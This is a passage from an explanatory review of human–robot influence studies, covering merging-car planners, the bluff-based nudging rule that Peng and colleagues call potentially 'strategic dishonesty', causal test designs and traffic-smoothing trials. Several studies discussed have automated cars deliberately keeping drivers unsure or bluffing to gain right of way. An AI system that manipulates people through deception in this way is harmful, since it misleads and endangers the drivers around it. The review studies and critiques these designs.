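A robot that people can't predict may be unpleasant to drive near. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) presents a merging car that weighs its influence on a human driver against the driver's trust. The paper keeps *z* and φ but gives them specific meanings. The strategy *z* is how much weight the driver currently puts on making progress and on avoiding a collision. φ runs from 0, if the driver sees the car as assertive, to 1, if the driver expects it to give way.

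The car estimates both with a particle filter, which represents a belief as a collection of guesses and gives more weight to those that best explain what happens. BAIT's filter has two layers: 20 guesses about φ, each with its own 50 guesses about *z*. At every time step, it does the following:

- It lets each guess about φ drift slightly and pulls the attached guesses about *z* towards the behaviour that φ would produce. A driver who expects the car to give way will put more weight on progress.
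- It compares the guesses about *z* with the driver's last five actions, using the noisy-choice formula.
- It reweights each guess about φ by how well its 50 guesses about *z* explain those actions. When the cars are close and the robot is ahead, it also uses the gap between them and how fast it is closing.

φ affects the driver's actions only through *z*, so actions alone are weak evidence about φ. For example, a driver may speed up because they expect the car to yield or because they are in a hurry.

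The planner then samples 100 possible sequences of moves and predicts how each would change the driver's belief. To save time, it carries forward only the average guess, which lets it plan in about 0.11 seconds per step. It scores each sequence with two costs:

influence cost = 0.8 × (1 − H)² + 0.2 × φ²

trust cost = 0.9 × H² + 0.1 × (1 − φ)²

H is the entropy of the driver's belief about whether the car will yield. The planner multiplies the influence cost by β and the trust cost by 1 − β, then minimises the sum. (This β is a setting of the car, not the rationality of the driver.) With H in bits, the costs at three values of φ are:

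| What the driver believes | φ | H | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car will certainly not yield | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| It could go either way | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| The car will certainly yield | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The influence version favors keeping drivers unsure whether the car will yield, even over making them certain that it won't. The trust version favors predictability, and gives much less weight to whether drivers expect the car to yield or to push ahead. Because the formula for "trust" measures predictability, the researchers had to ask people whether they trusted the car.

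BAIT's adaptive version uses either the influence cost or the trust cost for a whole encounter. It switches to influence if it has succeeded in fewer than 60% of its last five merges, or if φ is above 0.7, and returns to trust when neither condition holds. In all versions, the planner also effectively rules out any sequence whose average task cost plus one standard deviation exceeds a limit. The task cost covers collision avoidance and completing the merge, so this constraint protects everyone's safety and the car's own merge, but it doesn't limit how much the car may hold up the driver.

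Thirty people then drove in a simulator, with 20 merges against each version, and rated them from 1 to 7.

| Version | Median trust | Median comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5 | 5 |
| Adaptive | 3 | 4 |
| Influence | 2 | 2 |

Drivers made the most progress against the trust version, and their progress increased over the encounters. They made significantly less progress against the adaptive version (p < 0.01), and their progress against the adaptive and influence versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.811). Participants also trusted the adaptive version significantly more than the influence version (p = 0.013). Mun and colleagues conclude that the adaptive version keeps its influence while limiting the loss of trust.

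That is fair compared with the influence version, but a median of 3 out of 7 is below the midpoint, so the typical participant still leaned towards distrusting the adaptive car. Its ratings are also about what one would expect from a car that behaves like the trust version in some encounters and the influence version in others. Participants didn't drive against the earlier planners, so the study can't show directly that people trust BAIT more than those planners.

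In a separate demonstration, the adaptive version ran on a small electric vehicle and repeatedly merged in front of a second one driven by a person, who kept yielding over 10 encounters. Both vehicles had high-precision satellite positioning, so locating them was not a problem. The demonstration shows that the software can run in real time on a physical car. Mun and colleagues report no trust ratings or comparison with another planner for this demonstration, so all the evidence about trust comes from the simulator.

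### Is unpredictability necessary?

Some hard-to-predict robots kept their influence, but the studies don't show that unpredictability was the reason. In the study with 20 drivers, all three cars had the same reward, with no bonus for keeping people unsure. The planner based on the full framework chose actions to slow each driver down while allowing for how the driver might change. Participants may have found it hard to predict because it kept adjusting to them. That adjusting could have preserved its influence by itself, whereas random noise alone did not.

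An earlier simulation also suggests other causes. Sagheb and colleagues (2022) tested the entropy bonus against five kinds of simulated driver, and the bonus slowed all of them more than plain leader-follower planning did. Two kinds imitated recorded drivers, one always gave its best response, and another expected the car to repeat its recent paths. Only the fifth formed a belief about whether the car would coordinate. The bonus can't have slowed the other four by confusing such a belief, so the car may have got in their way more.

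Mun and colleagues tested the question more directly by changing the trust cost so that the car was predictably assertive. Simulated drivers progressed 1,963 units against this version, about as far as against the ordinary trust version (1,958) and much farther than against the influence version (1,534). The researchers conclude that predictability determines influence, whichever way the driver expects the car to act. But they had programmed the simulated driver to become cautious when its uncertainty was high and aggressive when it stayed low. Even a driver who was sure that the car would not yield would therefore turn aggressive, although yielding would be that driver's best choice in the merge game.

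The bluffing example suggests that predictability is harmful mainly when people can predict that the robot will back down. If drivers knew that the car would always carry on (*q* = 1), they would always yield, and the car would earn 3 every time. But it would also hit anyone who hadn't seen it. A safe car can't commit to always carrying on, so people need some other reason to let it through.

In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) gave people such a reason without making the car unpredictable. In their online game, a participant and an automated car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whoever started closer had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents per round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. The researchers called it bullying when a participant drove onto the bridge out of turn. A cautious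 car backed off when this happened.

The car was always cautious with one group, while with the other it punished bullying by blocking the bridge for 18 seconds in the next round, which limited the participant's pay for that round to about 2 cents. It then cooperated again if the participant respected the right of way. The car also sounded its horn when someone bullied it and throughout the punishment round.

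Each person played 20 rounds. All 16 people who bullied the cautious car did so more than once, compared with 17 of the 31 who bullied the punishing car (p = 0.0016, counting each person once). In a survey, 85% of participants with the punishing car described its driving as fair, close to the 91% for the cautious car. One participant wrote that a single punishment was enough to show that bullying wasn't worthwhile.

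The influence lasted because people understood what the car would do. Cooper and colleagues say that, without the horn, participants didn't understand why the car behaved as it did, so the horn may account for some of the effect. Blocking a real bridge for 18 seconds would also punish everyone queuing behind the offender. And the car enforced a rule that participants recognised, whereas Sagheb and colleagues' car slowed down people who had done nothing wrong.

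In *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025) object that unpredictability may be a form of "strategic dishonesty". They propose that a car commit publicly to a rule for when it will nudge forward at an intersection. In their example, drivers expect the car to go 20% of the time, and will wait until the way is clear only if they think the chance of it going is at least 40%. The car always nudges when it is about to go, and also nudges 22% of the time when it is about to stop.

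A driver who fully trusts this rule will see a nudge and put the chance that the car is going at 53%. Peng and colleagues assume a less trusting driver, whose belief is a weighted average of what they thought before and what the rule implies:

belief = 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 53% = 40%

This is just enough to make the driver wait. In simulation, 38% of drivers waited and nobody crashed. If the car nudged only when it intended to go, 20% would have waited. A car that wrongly assumed drivers trusted it completely used too small a nudge and crashed in 20% of encounters.

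Nearly half of the nudges under this rule are bluffs, since the car nudges in 37.5% of encounters but goes in only 20%. The rule therefore still depends on drivers being unsure, and it counts as honest only because the car has announced the odds. Most drivers seem unlikely to learn those odds. The simulation held trust fixed at 0.6, but if repeated bluffs lowered trust below 0.25, no nudge would work. Peng and colleagues have not tested the method with people.

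### When both sides want the same outcome

Except for avoiding collisions, the robot's goals were opposed to the drivers' in both of Sagheb and colleagues' driving studies. That makes it unsurprising that people learned to resist, and that a robot did better when they couldn't predict its next move. In a zero-sum game, a player often has to randomise to stop the opponent from exploiting its choices, as the robot did when it merged once in 14 encounters. The drone and BAIT studies were less extreme because the robots' goals were to cross a room or enter a lane, but the person still had to give something up.

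When a robot and its partner share a goal, the robot's unpredictability can hurt both. Suppose each chooses target A or B, and both earn 3 points if they meet at B, 1 if they meet at A and nothing otherwise. A partner who knows that the robot always chooses B will go there, and both earn 3 points every round. If the robot chooses at random, the partner's best option is still B, but they meet only half the time and earn 1.5 points on average.

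Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, studied influence in a task of this kind. Fifty-one people used a joystick to guide a robot arm clearing two bottles off a table. Beforehand, each person said which bottle they wanted to take first, and the researchers then made the other one the better choice for the robot. This imitates a case where, for example, the robot would drop one bottle unless it picked up the other first.

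One version of the robot always went for the better bottle, and another followed the person's preference. The third estimated how willing the person was to switch, as in the group's table-carrying work. Only the robot could move the bottles, so a robot rewarded only for task performance would have ignored the joystick. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore added a small penalty for each step on which the robot and the person disagreed. If the person kept insisting on the other bottle, the penalties would probably exceed the value of the better one, and the robot would give in.

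With this version, 12 of 16 people guided the robot to the better bottle in at least one of three trials. Only 2 of 17 changed their choice when the robot followed their preference. People trusted the adapting robot significantly more than the one that ignored them (p = 0.010), and rated it 3.94 out of 5 on average. They trusted it slightly less than the robot that followed their preference, but the difference was not significant. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), a summary of the group's experiments, reports the same pattern in the table-carrying and hallway tasks.

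The robot therefore influenced people without trying to confuse them. But people had only three trials with it, whereas drivers learned to get past the car over 12 encounters. In the model, a person's willingness to switch also never changes. Only 9 of the 16 people chose the better bottle in the last trial, so three who had switched earlier went back to their own choice. None of the studies compared predictable and unpredictable robots over dozens of encounters with a shared goal.

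In a shared task, a robot may also stop influencing people because its earlier influence worked. Someone who has seen the arm drop a bottle will probably start with the other bottle next time, so the robot won't need to steer them.

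## Testing whether the agent changed the person's behaviour

Someone who clears a table in a new order after working with a robot may have learned from it, or may just have changed their mind. A higher score for the pair doesn't show that the robot influenced the person, because the robot may have done its own part better, or the person may have improved with practice, as they would have with any partner.

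*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) shows that a team's score in Overcooked can be a misleading measure of cooperation. In some kitchens, one player can do all the work while the other stands idle, and the score may be about the same as if they had cooperated. The study paired real and simulated people with agents designed to work with strangers, then counted useful handoffs. In these, one player's action creates something the other's action needs, such as an onion on the counter, and the item ends up in a finished dish. Useful handoffs were consistently rare, even in teams with high scores. People may also make up for an idle agent, which then gets credit for their work. Counting handoffs is better than relying on the total score, but it doesn't show influence by itself, because the person might have passed just as many onions to any partner.

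To show influence, a researcher has to compare what a person did with what the same person would have done in the same situation if the agent had acted differently. If Y(*a*) is how much a driver slows after the car takes action *a*, the effect of nudging instead of holding back is Y(nudge) − Y(hold back). Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same encounter, so experiments estimate the average difference over many people or encounters. The same comparison applies to whole policies as well as single actions. This comparison tests only one of the two conditions in Sagheb and colleagues' definition of influence, which also requires the robot to benefit.

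### Five designs

The table lists the main designs, strongest first.

| Design | What it rules out | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the agent's actions at random | Differences between people, practice, and anything in the situation that affects both sides | Effects of earlier actions that carry over to later ones |
| Have each person meet several agents in random or balanced order (a crossover) | Lasting differences between people, and most effects of practice | Habits that people learn with one agent and keep with the next |
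| Remove the agent | The person would have done the same alone | Any other agent might have had the same effect |
| Use a partner that the agent can't influence | The agent's own work explains the whole gain | The agent may adapt to people without changing them |
| Compare the same person before and after | Lasting differences between people | Practice, tiredness and changes in the task |

Health researchers call the first design a micro-randomised trial when they randomise repeatedly for each person. In the trial that *Personalizing digital mental health* describes, a text-messaging programme picked at random from seven options for each person every day for 60 days: six kinds of advice, or no message. Three hours later, it asked people to rate their mood. Because the choice was random, it didn't depend on the kind of day someone was having. A self-driving car could do something similar by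 choosing at random between nudging and holding back whenever its planner rates both as safe.

A trial like this measures the effect of an action on people who are used to random actions. If the car nudges half the time, drivers may learn to expect that and might respond differently to a car that always nudges. To test a policy, researchers have to assign whole policies rather than individual actions. They can give each person one policy, which takes more people, or give everyone several in turn.

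*Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction* (Jiang, Croft and Burke, 2024) used a crossover design in which 26 people played 100 rounds of a corridor game with each of three agents, in random order. In each round, the person and the agent walked towards each other, each with a private goal of either meeting or passing. During training, one agent had received a bonus when the other player's past moves affected its own, another had received a penalty for this, and the third had received neither. "Influence" in this paper therefore mainly means the other player's influence on the agent, which the researchers expected to make the agent easier to interpret.

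The analysis accounted for differences in people's skill at the game and found no significant effect of order (p = 0.551). When both sides had the same goal, people succeeded more often with the responsive agent than with the unresponsive one (p = 0.022). The difference was small. If people succeeded 60% of the time with the responsive agent, the estimate implies they would succeed about 55% of the time with the unresponsive one. No other comparison between two agents was significant.

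The crossover gives some evidence that the choice of agent affected how often people succeeded, but not that people behaved differently. When both want to meet, an agent that follows the person's sidesteps will meet them more often even if the person walks exactly as before. Comparing people's moves in similar positions would be a more direct test.

Removing the agent is easy in a simulator but harder in traffic. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) uses a planner that predicts what a driver would do without the autonomous car and attributes any change to that car. The paper argues that this is a useful approximation but acknowledges that the driver may be braking for someone three cars ahead.

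Editing a video to change how a robot moves can't show how the new movement would have affected the people around it. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) used edited videos of a robot with a person following it. The researchers couldn't predict how the follower or passers-by would have reacted to the change, so they left those people's movements as recorded. Viewers can still judge the robot in such videos.

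Hong and colleagues' Overcooked study used the two weakest designs, a scripted partner that always picked up onions and a comparison of the start of each game with the end. A before-and-after comparison is much stronger with a second group that plays with an ordinary agent, because researchers can subtract that group's gain from the first group's.

### Seeing a merge and choosing to merge

Car companies have far more recordings of traffic than they could get from experiments. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) used recordings of 19 million traffic scenes to train a model to predict what one car will do if another takes a given path. In 95% of the training examples, the model received the path that one car went on to take. In the rest it received no future path, so it also learned to predict without one. Giving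 the model one car's future path reduced its average prediction error for other cars by about 10%.

The researchers then measured how much car A's path changes the prediction for car B:

I(A, B) = average of D(P(B's path | A's path), P(B's path))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the average is over the paths that A might take. Tolstaya and colleagues call the result an interactivity score and describe D as the degree of influence that A has on B. But I(A, B) always equals I(B, A), so the score can't show which car influenced the other. The score also picked out two cars that slowed down side by side because a traffic light had changed. Tolstaya and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish correlation from causation.

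An example with numbers shows how large this error can be. Suppose heavy and light traffic are equally common. Cars merge 80% of the time in heavy traffic and 20% of the time in light traffic. Drivers slow down 90% of the time in heavy traffic and 10% of the time in light traffic, whatever the merging car does. In 200 encounters, the recordings would on average show the following:

| Traffic | Merges | Slowed after a merge | No merge | Slowed without a merge |
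|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 80 | 72 | 20 | 18 |
| Light | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 100 | 26 |

Drivers slow after 74% of merges and 26% of the time otherwise, although merging has no effect on whether they slow. A model that doesn't account for how heavy the traffic is would give merging and slowing an interactivity score of 0.17 bits, when the true influence is zero. A planner that relied on this model in light traffic would predict that 74% of drivers would slow for a merge, when only 10% would.

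If the car decided whether to merge by tossing a coin, half its merges would happen in heavy traffic, and drivers would slow 50% of the time whether it merged or not. A researcher who knows the traffic level can get the same answer from the recordings. Drivers slow 90% of the time in heavy traffic and 10% of the time in light traffic, with or without a merge. Averaging the two rates gives 50% in both cases. This method corrects only for causes that somebody recorded.

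Following one driver through many merges wouldn't show whether the agent changed the driver's behaviour, because the traffic also changes from one merge to the next. *Realizing the potential of mobile interventions for education* explains that, in studies of students, comparing people with themselves rules out causes that stay constant but not those that vary over time.

### Drivers who seem to know the plan

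*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) objects to conditional prediction for a different reason, which applies even when both cars face the same known traffic. It distinguishes P(response | plan), how likely a response is when a path appears in recordings, from P(response | do(plan)), how likely it is if the car carries out that path regardless of what the other driver does. A conditional model receives the whole path at once, so it predicts as if the other driver had known the plan in advance. The recorded car was also reacting to the other driver, and often sped up through a junction because that driver was already giving way.

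The researchers simulated two cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths crossed. The human-driven car was travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5, so the robot would normally have yielded. Instead, it accelerated hard to 10 metres per second. The conditional prediction was that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. When the researchers simulated the robot carrying out the plan, the human sometimes didn't yield, and collisions were possible. Even when the human did yield, they started braking much later than the prediction implied.

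Tang and colleagues also devised a test for this error that needs only recordings. They divided the robot's next 6 seconds into three equal parts and measured how much each part improved the prediction of what others would do in the first 2 seconds. The last two parts should add nothing, because people can't react to a move that hasn't happened. In a forecasting model called Trajectron++, each of these later parts added roughly a third as much as the first. When the researchers stopped the model from using later moves in its early predictions, their contribution fell to about zero.

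On one standard measure of accuracy, though, the flawed version scored better. It improved on a forecast made without the robot's plan by 13.4%, compared with 4.8% for the corrected version. The two were about equal on the other measures. Ranking models by how well they match recordings can therefore favour one that overestimates the robot's influence.

This test would not detect the traffic problem, because in that case the merge does come before the slowing. Tang and colleagues regard passing it as only a basic requirement, since a planner may also evaluate paths that nobody in the recordings took. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) similarly argues that feeding an action into a model isn't enough to show what an untried action would cause, and that stronger claims need explicit causal assumptions.

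### Looking for influential actions in a conversation

*Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to identify which robot movements affect people. In eight recorded sessions, six people talked to a human operator through a robot with a video screen. The operator moved the robot forwards and backwards and turned it left and right, while a camera measured its distance from the person. The sessions produced about 15 minutes of data in total.

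A neural network predicted the distance a tenth of a second ahead, along with its own uncertainty. It made each prediction twice, once using the last 2 seconds of distances and robot movements, and once with all but the last half-second of movements hidden. The difference is called transfer entropy:

T = H(next distance | distances, recent movements) − H(next distance | distances, all movements)

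H is entropy, so T is positive when the older movements make the next distance easier to predict. The researchers called movements influential if they came just before a peak in T. Most of these occurred either when the robot finished moving forwards, after which people tended to step back, or when it began to move backwards, and people followed at once.

Both patterns are plausible, since people like to keep a comfortable distance in conversation. But the paper counts an action as influential if it reduces uncertainty about what comes next, and an action can predict behaviour without influencing it. In the traffic example, uncertainty about whether the driver will slow down falls from 1 bit to 0.83 bits once we know that a car has merged. If nothing in the driver's earlier behaviour revealed the traffic level, this method would count the merge as influential. In the robot study, the operator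 chose when to move the robot, perhaps partly in response to the person or the conversation, and the paper describes no randomisation.

The measurement also combines the person's movements with the robot's, because the distance between them changes when either moves. To correct for this, the researchers included the last half-second of robot movements in both predictions, but tracking the person's own position would be more reliable. Some peaks will appear by chance in any noisy recording, and repeating the analysis with the robot's movements shuffled would show how many to expect.

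The method is best suited to suggesting which movements to test. An operator could follow random prompts to move forwards, move backwards or stay still, and the researchers could compare how far people stepped in each case. They describe the dataset as relatively small and suggest trying causal models in future work.

### A checklist for influence studies

- Treat people, not encounters, as the unit of analysis. One person's encounters resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.3, an average over 600 encounters from 20 people is only about as precise as an average over 62 encounters from 62 people. A simple solution is to calculate one difference per person and test those.
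- Let people practise until their scores level off, preferably with an ordinary agent present. Sagheb and colleagues' drivers practised to an expert level, but on an empty road.
- Include enough encounters to see people adapt, and compare early ones with late ones. Influence faded within 12 encounters in Sagheb and colleagues' first driving study. In a six-week trial that *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity* summarises, chance decided whether people received a phone prompt to be active. The prompts raised step counts by 24% on average, but the effect didn't last consistently.
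- Record what the agent did and what the person did separately. For a merge, this means the driver's braking as well as the car's progress.

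## How drivers and traffic respond to automated cars

Researchers can measure how drivers respond to a manoeuvre by using a car that follows a script instead of a planner. Every driver then sees the manoeuvre performed the same way, and researchers can choose the next one at random. A scripted car is simpler to study because it doesn't keep adjusting to the driver, but this also makes it less like the cars that planners control.

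### An oncoming car that slows down

In *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024) studied 19 people aged 22 to 28 in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. The drivers repeatedly turned left across the path of an oncoming automated car, which was scripted and had the right of way. A truck blocked the drivers' view until they had stopped, then pulled away to reveal the car 80 metres off. At its initial speed, the car would arrive in either 4.5 or 5.5 seconds.

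After a quarter of a second, the car spent the next 2 seconds holding its speed, speeding up, slowing down, or making one of two "nudges", in which it slowed or sped up for a second and then returned to its original speed. All the speed changes were at 4 metres per second squared. Each person faced every combination of manoeuvre and arrival time 20 times in random order, for a total of 3,800 decisions. The table shows how often a typical driver would turn first, calculated from the regression that Zgonnikov and colleagues fitted to these decisions.

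| What the car did | Goes first, car 4.5 s away | Goes first, car 5.5 s away |
|---|---|---|
| Sped up for 2 seconds | 13% | 48% |
| Sped up, then returned to its original speed | 22% | 64% |
| Held its speed | 25% | 67% |
| Slowed, then returned to its original speed | 35% | 77% |
| Slowed for 2 seconds | 60% | 90% |

The slowing nudge made people significantly more likely to go (p < 0.001), but the speeding-up nudge had no significant effect (p = 0.35). Both longer manoeuvres had significant effects. The regression included differences in how willing people were to turn, but not in how much each manoeuvre affected them, so it probably overstates how certain the results are for drivers in general.

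People who went decided about a second sooner than people who stayed. Neither nudge significantly changed how long they took. When the car slowed for the full 2 seconds, decisions to go took 0.26 seconds longer (p < 0.001), mostly when the car had started 5.5 seconds away. The timing data are incomplete because in 30% of the decisions to go, the driver had pressed the accelerator before the car came into view. The researchers asked people to press a button when they decided to stay, but people forgot 11% of the time.

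Zgonnikov and colleagues explain the decisions with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for going or for staying. In the version that fitted best, evidence for going builds up at a rate of

0.55 × (T + 0.005 × *d* − 6.8)

where *d* is the distance to the car in metres and T is the time in seconds that the car would take to arrive at its current speed. Negative values push the driver towards staying. The model also starts about two thirds of the way to the "go" threshold, perhaps because the task was to turn left. Adding a separate term for the car's acceleration did not improve it. This suggests that drivers were responding to how far away the car seemed, and did not treat slowing down as a separate signal that it would yield.

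The formula may also help explain why only one of the nudges worked. For the car that starts 5.5 seconds away, T is 4.3 seconds after 1.25 seconds at constant speed. If the car has been slowing during that time, T is 6.1 seconds, and if it has been speeding up, T is 3.2 seconds. Slowing therefore adds 1.8 seconds to the apparent gap, while speeding up by the same amount removes only about 1 second.

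The slowing nudge could be dangerous for the same reason. When T is 6.1 seconds, the car is about to speed up again and will arrive in 4.5 seconds, so a driver who goes because of the nudge has less time than the car's speed suggests. Zgonnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the nudge briefly signals yielding and then takes the signal back, and they don't recommend that real cars use it. Participants could press a button when the car's behaviour seemed confusing or strange. They did so slightly more often for the slowing nudge than for constant speed (p = 0.03), and far more often when the car slowed for the full 2 seconds, usually when they had decided to stay.

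### Cars that adapt at an intersection

In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared two scripted cars, which did the same thing whatever the driver did, with one that responded to the driver. Fifty New York City residents used a virtual-reality simulator with a headset, steering wheel and pedals. Each drove through 12 intersections without traffic lights, where an automated car timed its approach to arrive when they did.

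The adaptive car repeatedly checked whether to cross, using a neural network trained on earlier recordings of pairs of human drivers. It slowed down until the network's output was to cross. The "non-yield" car drove straight through, while the "yield" car slowed down, crept up to the intersection at a steady speed and then went through. Each participant encountered all three cars in four road layouts, in random order.

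Participants rated the adaptive car the most familiar, averaging 8.3 out of 10, compared with 7.4 for the non-yield car and 7.3 for the yield car. They were also more relaxed and less stressed with the adaptive car than with either of the others (p < 0.001 for each comparison). They reported more hesitation with the yield car than with the adaptive or non-yield car (p = 0.007 for both), and hesitation did not differ between the latter two.

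The yield car never quite gave way, so the extra hesitation doesn't necessarily show that drivers dislike a car that does. One participant couldn't tell whether the yield car would wait or slowly roll through. The non-yield car's behavior was clearer. Of the 34 people who commented on it, 20 called it aggressive, but one said it took little thought to see that they should yield.

The study reports only ratings and interviews. The simulator also recorded steering and braking, but Yang and colleagues left those results for a separate publication. The paper therefore doesn't show how often people went first, how long they took to decide, or whether the adaptive car changed either.

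The interviews also suggest that an automated car should not assume people follow the official rule, which requires the driver on the left to yield when two cars reach an intersection like these at the same time. When asked how they generally decide whether to yield, only 4 of the 50 participants mentioned this rule, while 46 mentioned who arrived first.

### One steady car in a ring of traffic

A car can also influence drivers it never interacts with directly. In dense traffic, a driver who brakes slightly too hard makes the driver behind brake even harder. Even without a crash or roadworks, this disturbance can grow into a stop-and-go wave that travels backwards along the road.

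One car can absorb a wave by driving at the average speed of the traffic. Suppose the car ahead alternates between 10 metres per second and 5, for 10 seconds each. A car that holds a steady 7.5 falls 25 metres further behind during the fast phase and makes up those 25 metres during the slow phase. The drivers behind it then have a steady car to follow. This requires at least 25 metres of spare room, which another driver may try to fill.

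In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested this on a closed track. In each of three runs, 21 or 22 cars drove around a single-lane ring 260 metres long. The researchers told the drivers to follow the car ahead and to close any gap that opened up. Stop-and-go waves appeared in every run, and one car then changed how it drove. The table compares the first period with waves to the best period of control.

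| How the one car was controlled | Spread of speeds (standard deviation, m/s) | Fuel use | Hard braking per car per km | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, with a speed set by an observer | 3.31 to 0.64 | −42.5% | 8.58 to 0.12 | +14.1% |
| Trained human, with a speed set by an observer | 2.36 to 1.19 | −22.1% | 9.50 to 2.27 | +9.8% |
| Software that estimated the average speed itself | 3.85 to 1.74 | −28.1% | 9.66 to 2.47 | −2.5% |

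Choosing the best period makes the results look better, and there were only three short runs. Still, there is good evidence that the controlled car caused the improvement. In the first two runs, the waves returned when the car went back to ordinary driving, which would be unlikely if the other drivers had simply improved with practice. In the first run, a wave also returned when the observer set the speed to 8 metres per second, slightly faster than the traffic could sustain.

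The second run shows that a person with a speedometer and a target speed could do much the same thing as the automated car. Both need only a very simple model of other drivers, in which people tend to follow the car ahead, rather than knowledge of what any particular driver wants.

Drivers on the ring, though, could not overtake or change lanes, while a driver on a real highway who dislikes the gap ahead of the steady car can pass the car and move into the gap.

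### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In the next test, in November 2022, a group of universities and carmakers put 100 specially equipped cars into ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed* gives the dates as 14 to 18 November. The cars controlled only their speed and following distance, and a person still sat at the wheel.

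*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with two layers. A central server combined speeds reported by the cars with commercial traffic data, which arrived about 3 minutes late, and suggested a target speed for each stretch of road. A controller in each car then determined how to follow the suggestion. In 97 of the cars, the controller was a program trained by reinforcement learning. It adjusted the settings of the car's adaptive cruise control, in some cars by electronically pressing the buttons on the steering wheel.

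The program had learned in a simulator, where its car followed recordings of real drivers on the same highway and a line of simulated cars followed behind. At each time step, its reward was

1 − *c*₁ × (acceleration)² − *c*₂ × (speed − target speed)² − *c*₃ × (average fuel use) − *c*₄ × (1 if the gap is too small or too large)

where *c*₁ to *c*₄ set how much each term matters. The fuel term is an average over several vehicles, so the program had a reason to consider the traffic and not just its own car. The last term discouraged it from leaving a huge gap, which would have smoothed its own speed at other drivers' expense.

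The most detailed road result comes from *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023), which followed one of the other three cars, a Toyota RAV4, through the morning rush hour on 16 November. The car's controller calculated three accelerations: one to avoid hitting the car ahead, one to reach the target speed, and one to respond smoothly when the car ahead changed speed. It then used the lowest. A system of 276 roadside cameras tracked the surrounding vehicles.

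As the RAV4 passed through one wave, the variance of speeds was 19.6 among the vehicles up to 1,400 metres ahead of it and 9.4 among those up to 400 metres behind, a reduction of 52%. The reduction shrank to 41% when Hayat and colleagues included vehicles up to 800 metres behind, and to 22% at 1,000 metres. At 1,400 metres, the variance was 5% higher behind the car than ahead of it.

The fall looks smaller when measured by standard deviation, the square root of variance, which was the measure used for the ring. The standard deviation fell from 4.4 to 3.1 metres per second, or about 31%, compared with 50% to 81% on the ring. One would expect a smaller effect on a four-lane highway, where drivers can change lanes and new waves can start behind the car.

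Hayat and colleagues also looked at a lane without a controlled car, where the wave kept travelling backwards through the traffic. This makes it less likely that the wave was dying out anyway. But they report only one car passing through one wave, so it isn't clear how often the result would repeat. The controller also switched off sometimes, such as when another car cut in closely, and the driver then had to restore the gap.

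For the trial as a whole, *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), brainai-pro's summary of a post by Berkeley's AI research group, gives energy savings of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars. This is weaker evidence than the camera data, because the summary leaves out what the researchers compared those cars with. Traffic near a controlled car could differ from other traffic for reasons unrelated to the car, such as the time of day or the lane.

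### Moving drivers into other lanes

Damping a traffic wave requires very little of the drivers behind. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) proposes a more ambitious scheme, in which automated cars rearrange the traffic. The researchers tested it only in a computer simulation, with no human drivers.

The idea is that automated cars can follow each other closely but have to leave a normal gap behind a human driver. A road therefore holds more cars if the automated ones travel together. If a share α of the cars are automated, the average length of road that each car takes up is

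- L + *h* − α² × (*h* − *h*′) if the cars are in random order
- L + *h* − α × (*h* − *h*′) if the automated cars are all together

where L is the length of a car, *h* is the normal gap and *h*′ is the short gap. The first formula has α² because a short gap needs two automated cars in a row. Lazar and colleagues give a realistic example with a 4-metre car and gaps of 30 and 11 metres. If half the cars are automated, each car takes up 29.25 metres in random order and 24.5 metres when the automated cars are together. Each kilometre of lane then holds about 41 cars instead of 34, an increase of 19%. The most that rearranging can gain with these gaps is about 20%.

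A gain of that size could greatly reduce delays on a busy road. Lazar and colleagues estimate that 20% more capacity would halve the congestion delay, using a standard formula in which delay rises with the fourth power of traffic.

The automated cars first move into their assigned lanes. If a human driver is behind one of them in a lane reserved for automated cars, that car then slows down until the driver changes lanes. Finally, the automated cars in the remaining lane, which they share with human drivers, group together. Each automated car uses Sadigh and colleagues' leader-follower planner to predict how one nearby driver will respond.

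In simulations with 20 cars on a two-lane road, capacity mostly fell between the values for random order and perfect grouping. But the simulated drivers maximised the kind of reward the planner assumed, so the simulations couldn't show what happens when the planner's model of people is wrong. Lazar and colleagues point out that differences between real people could greatly affect the results.

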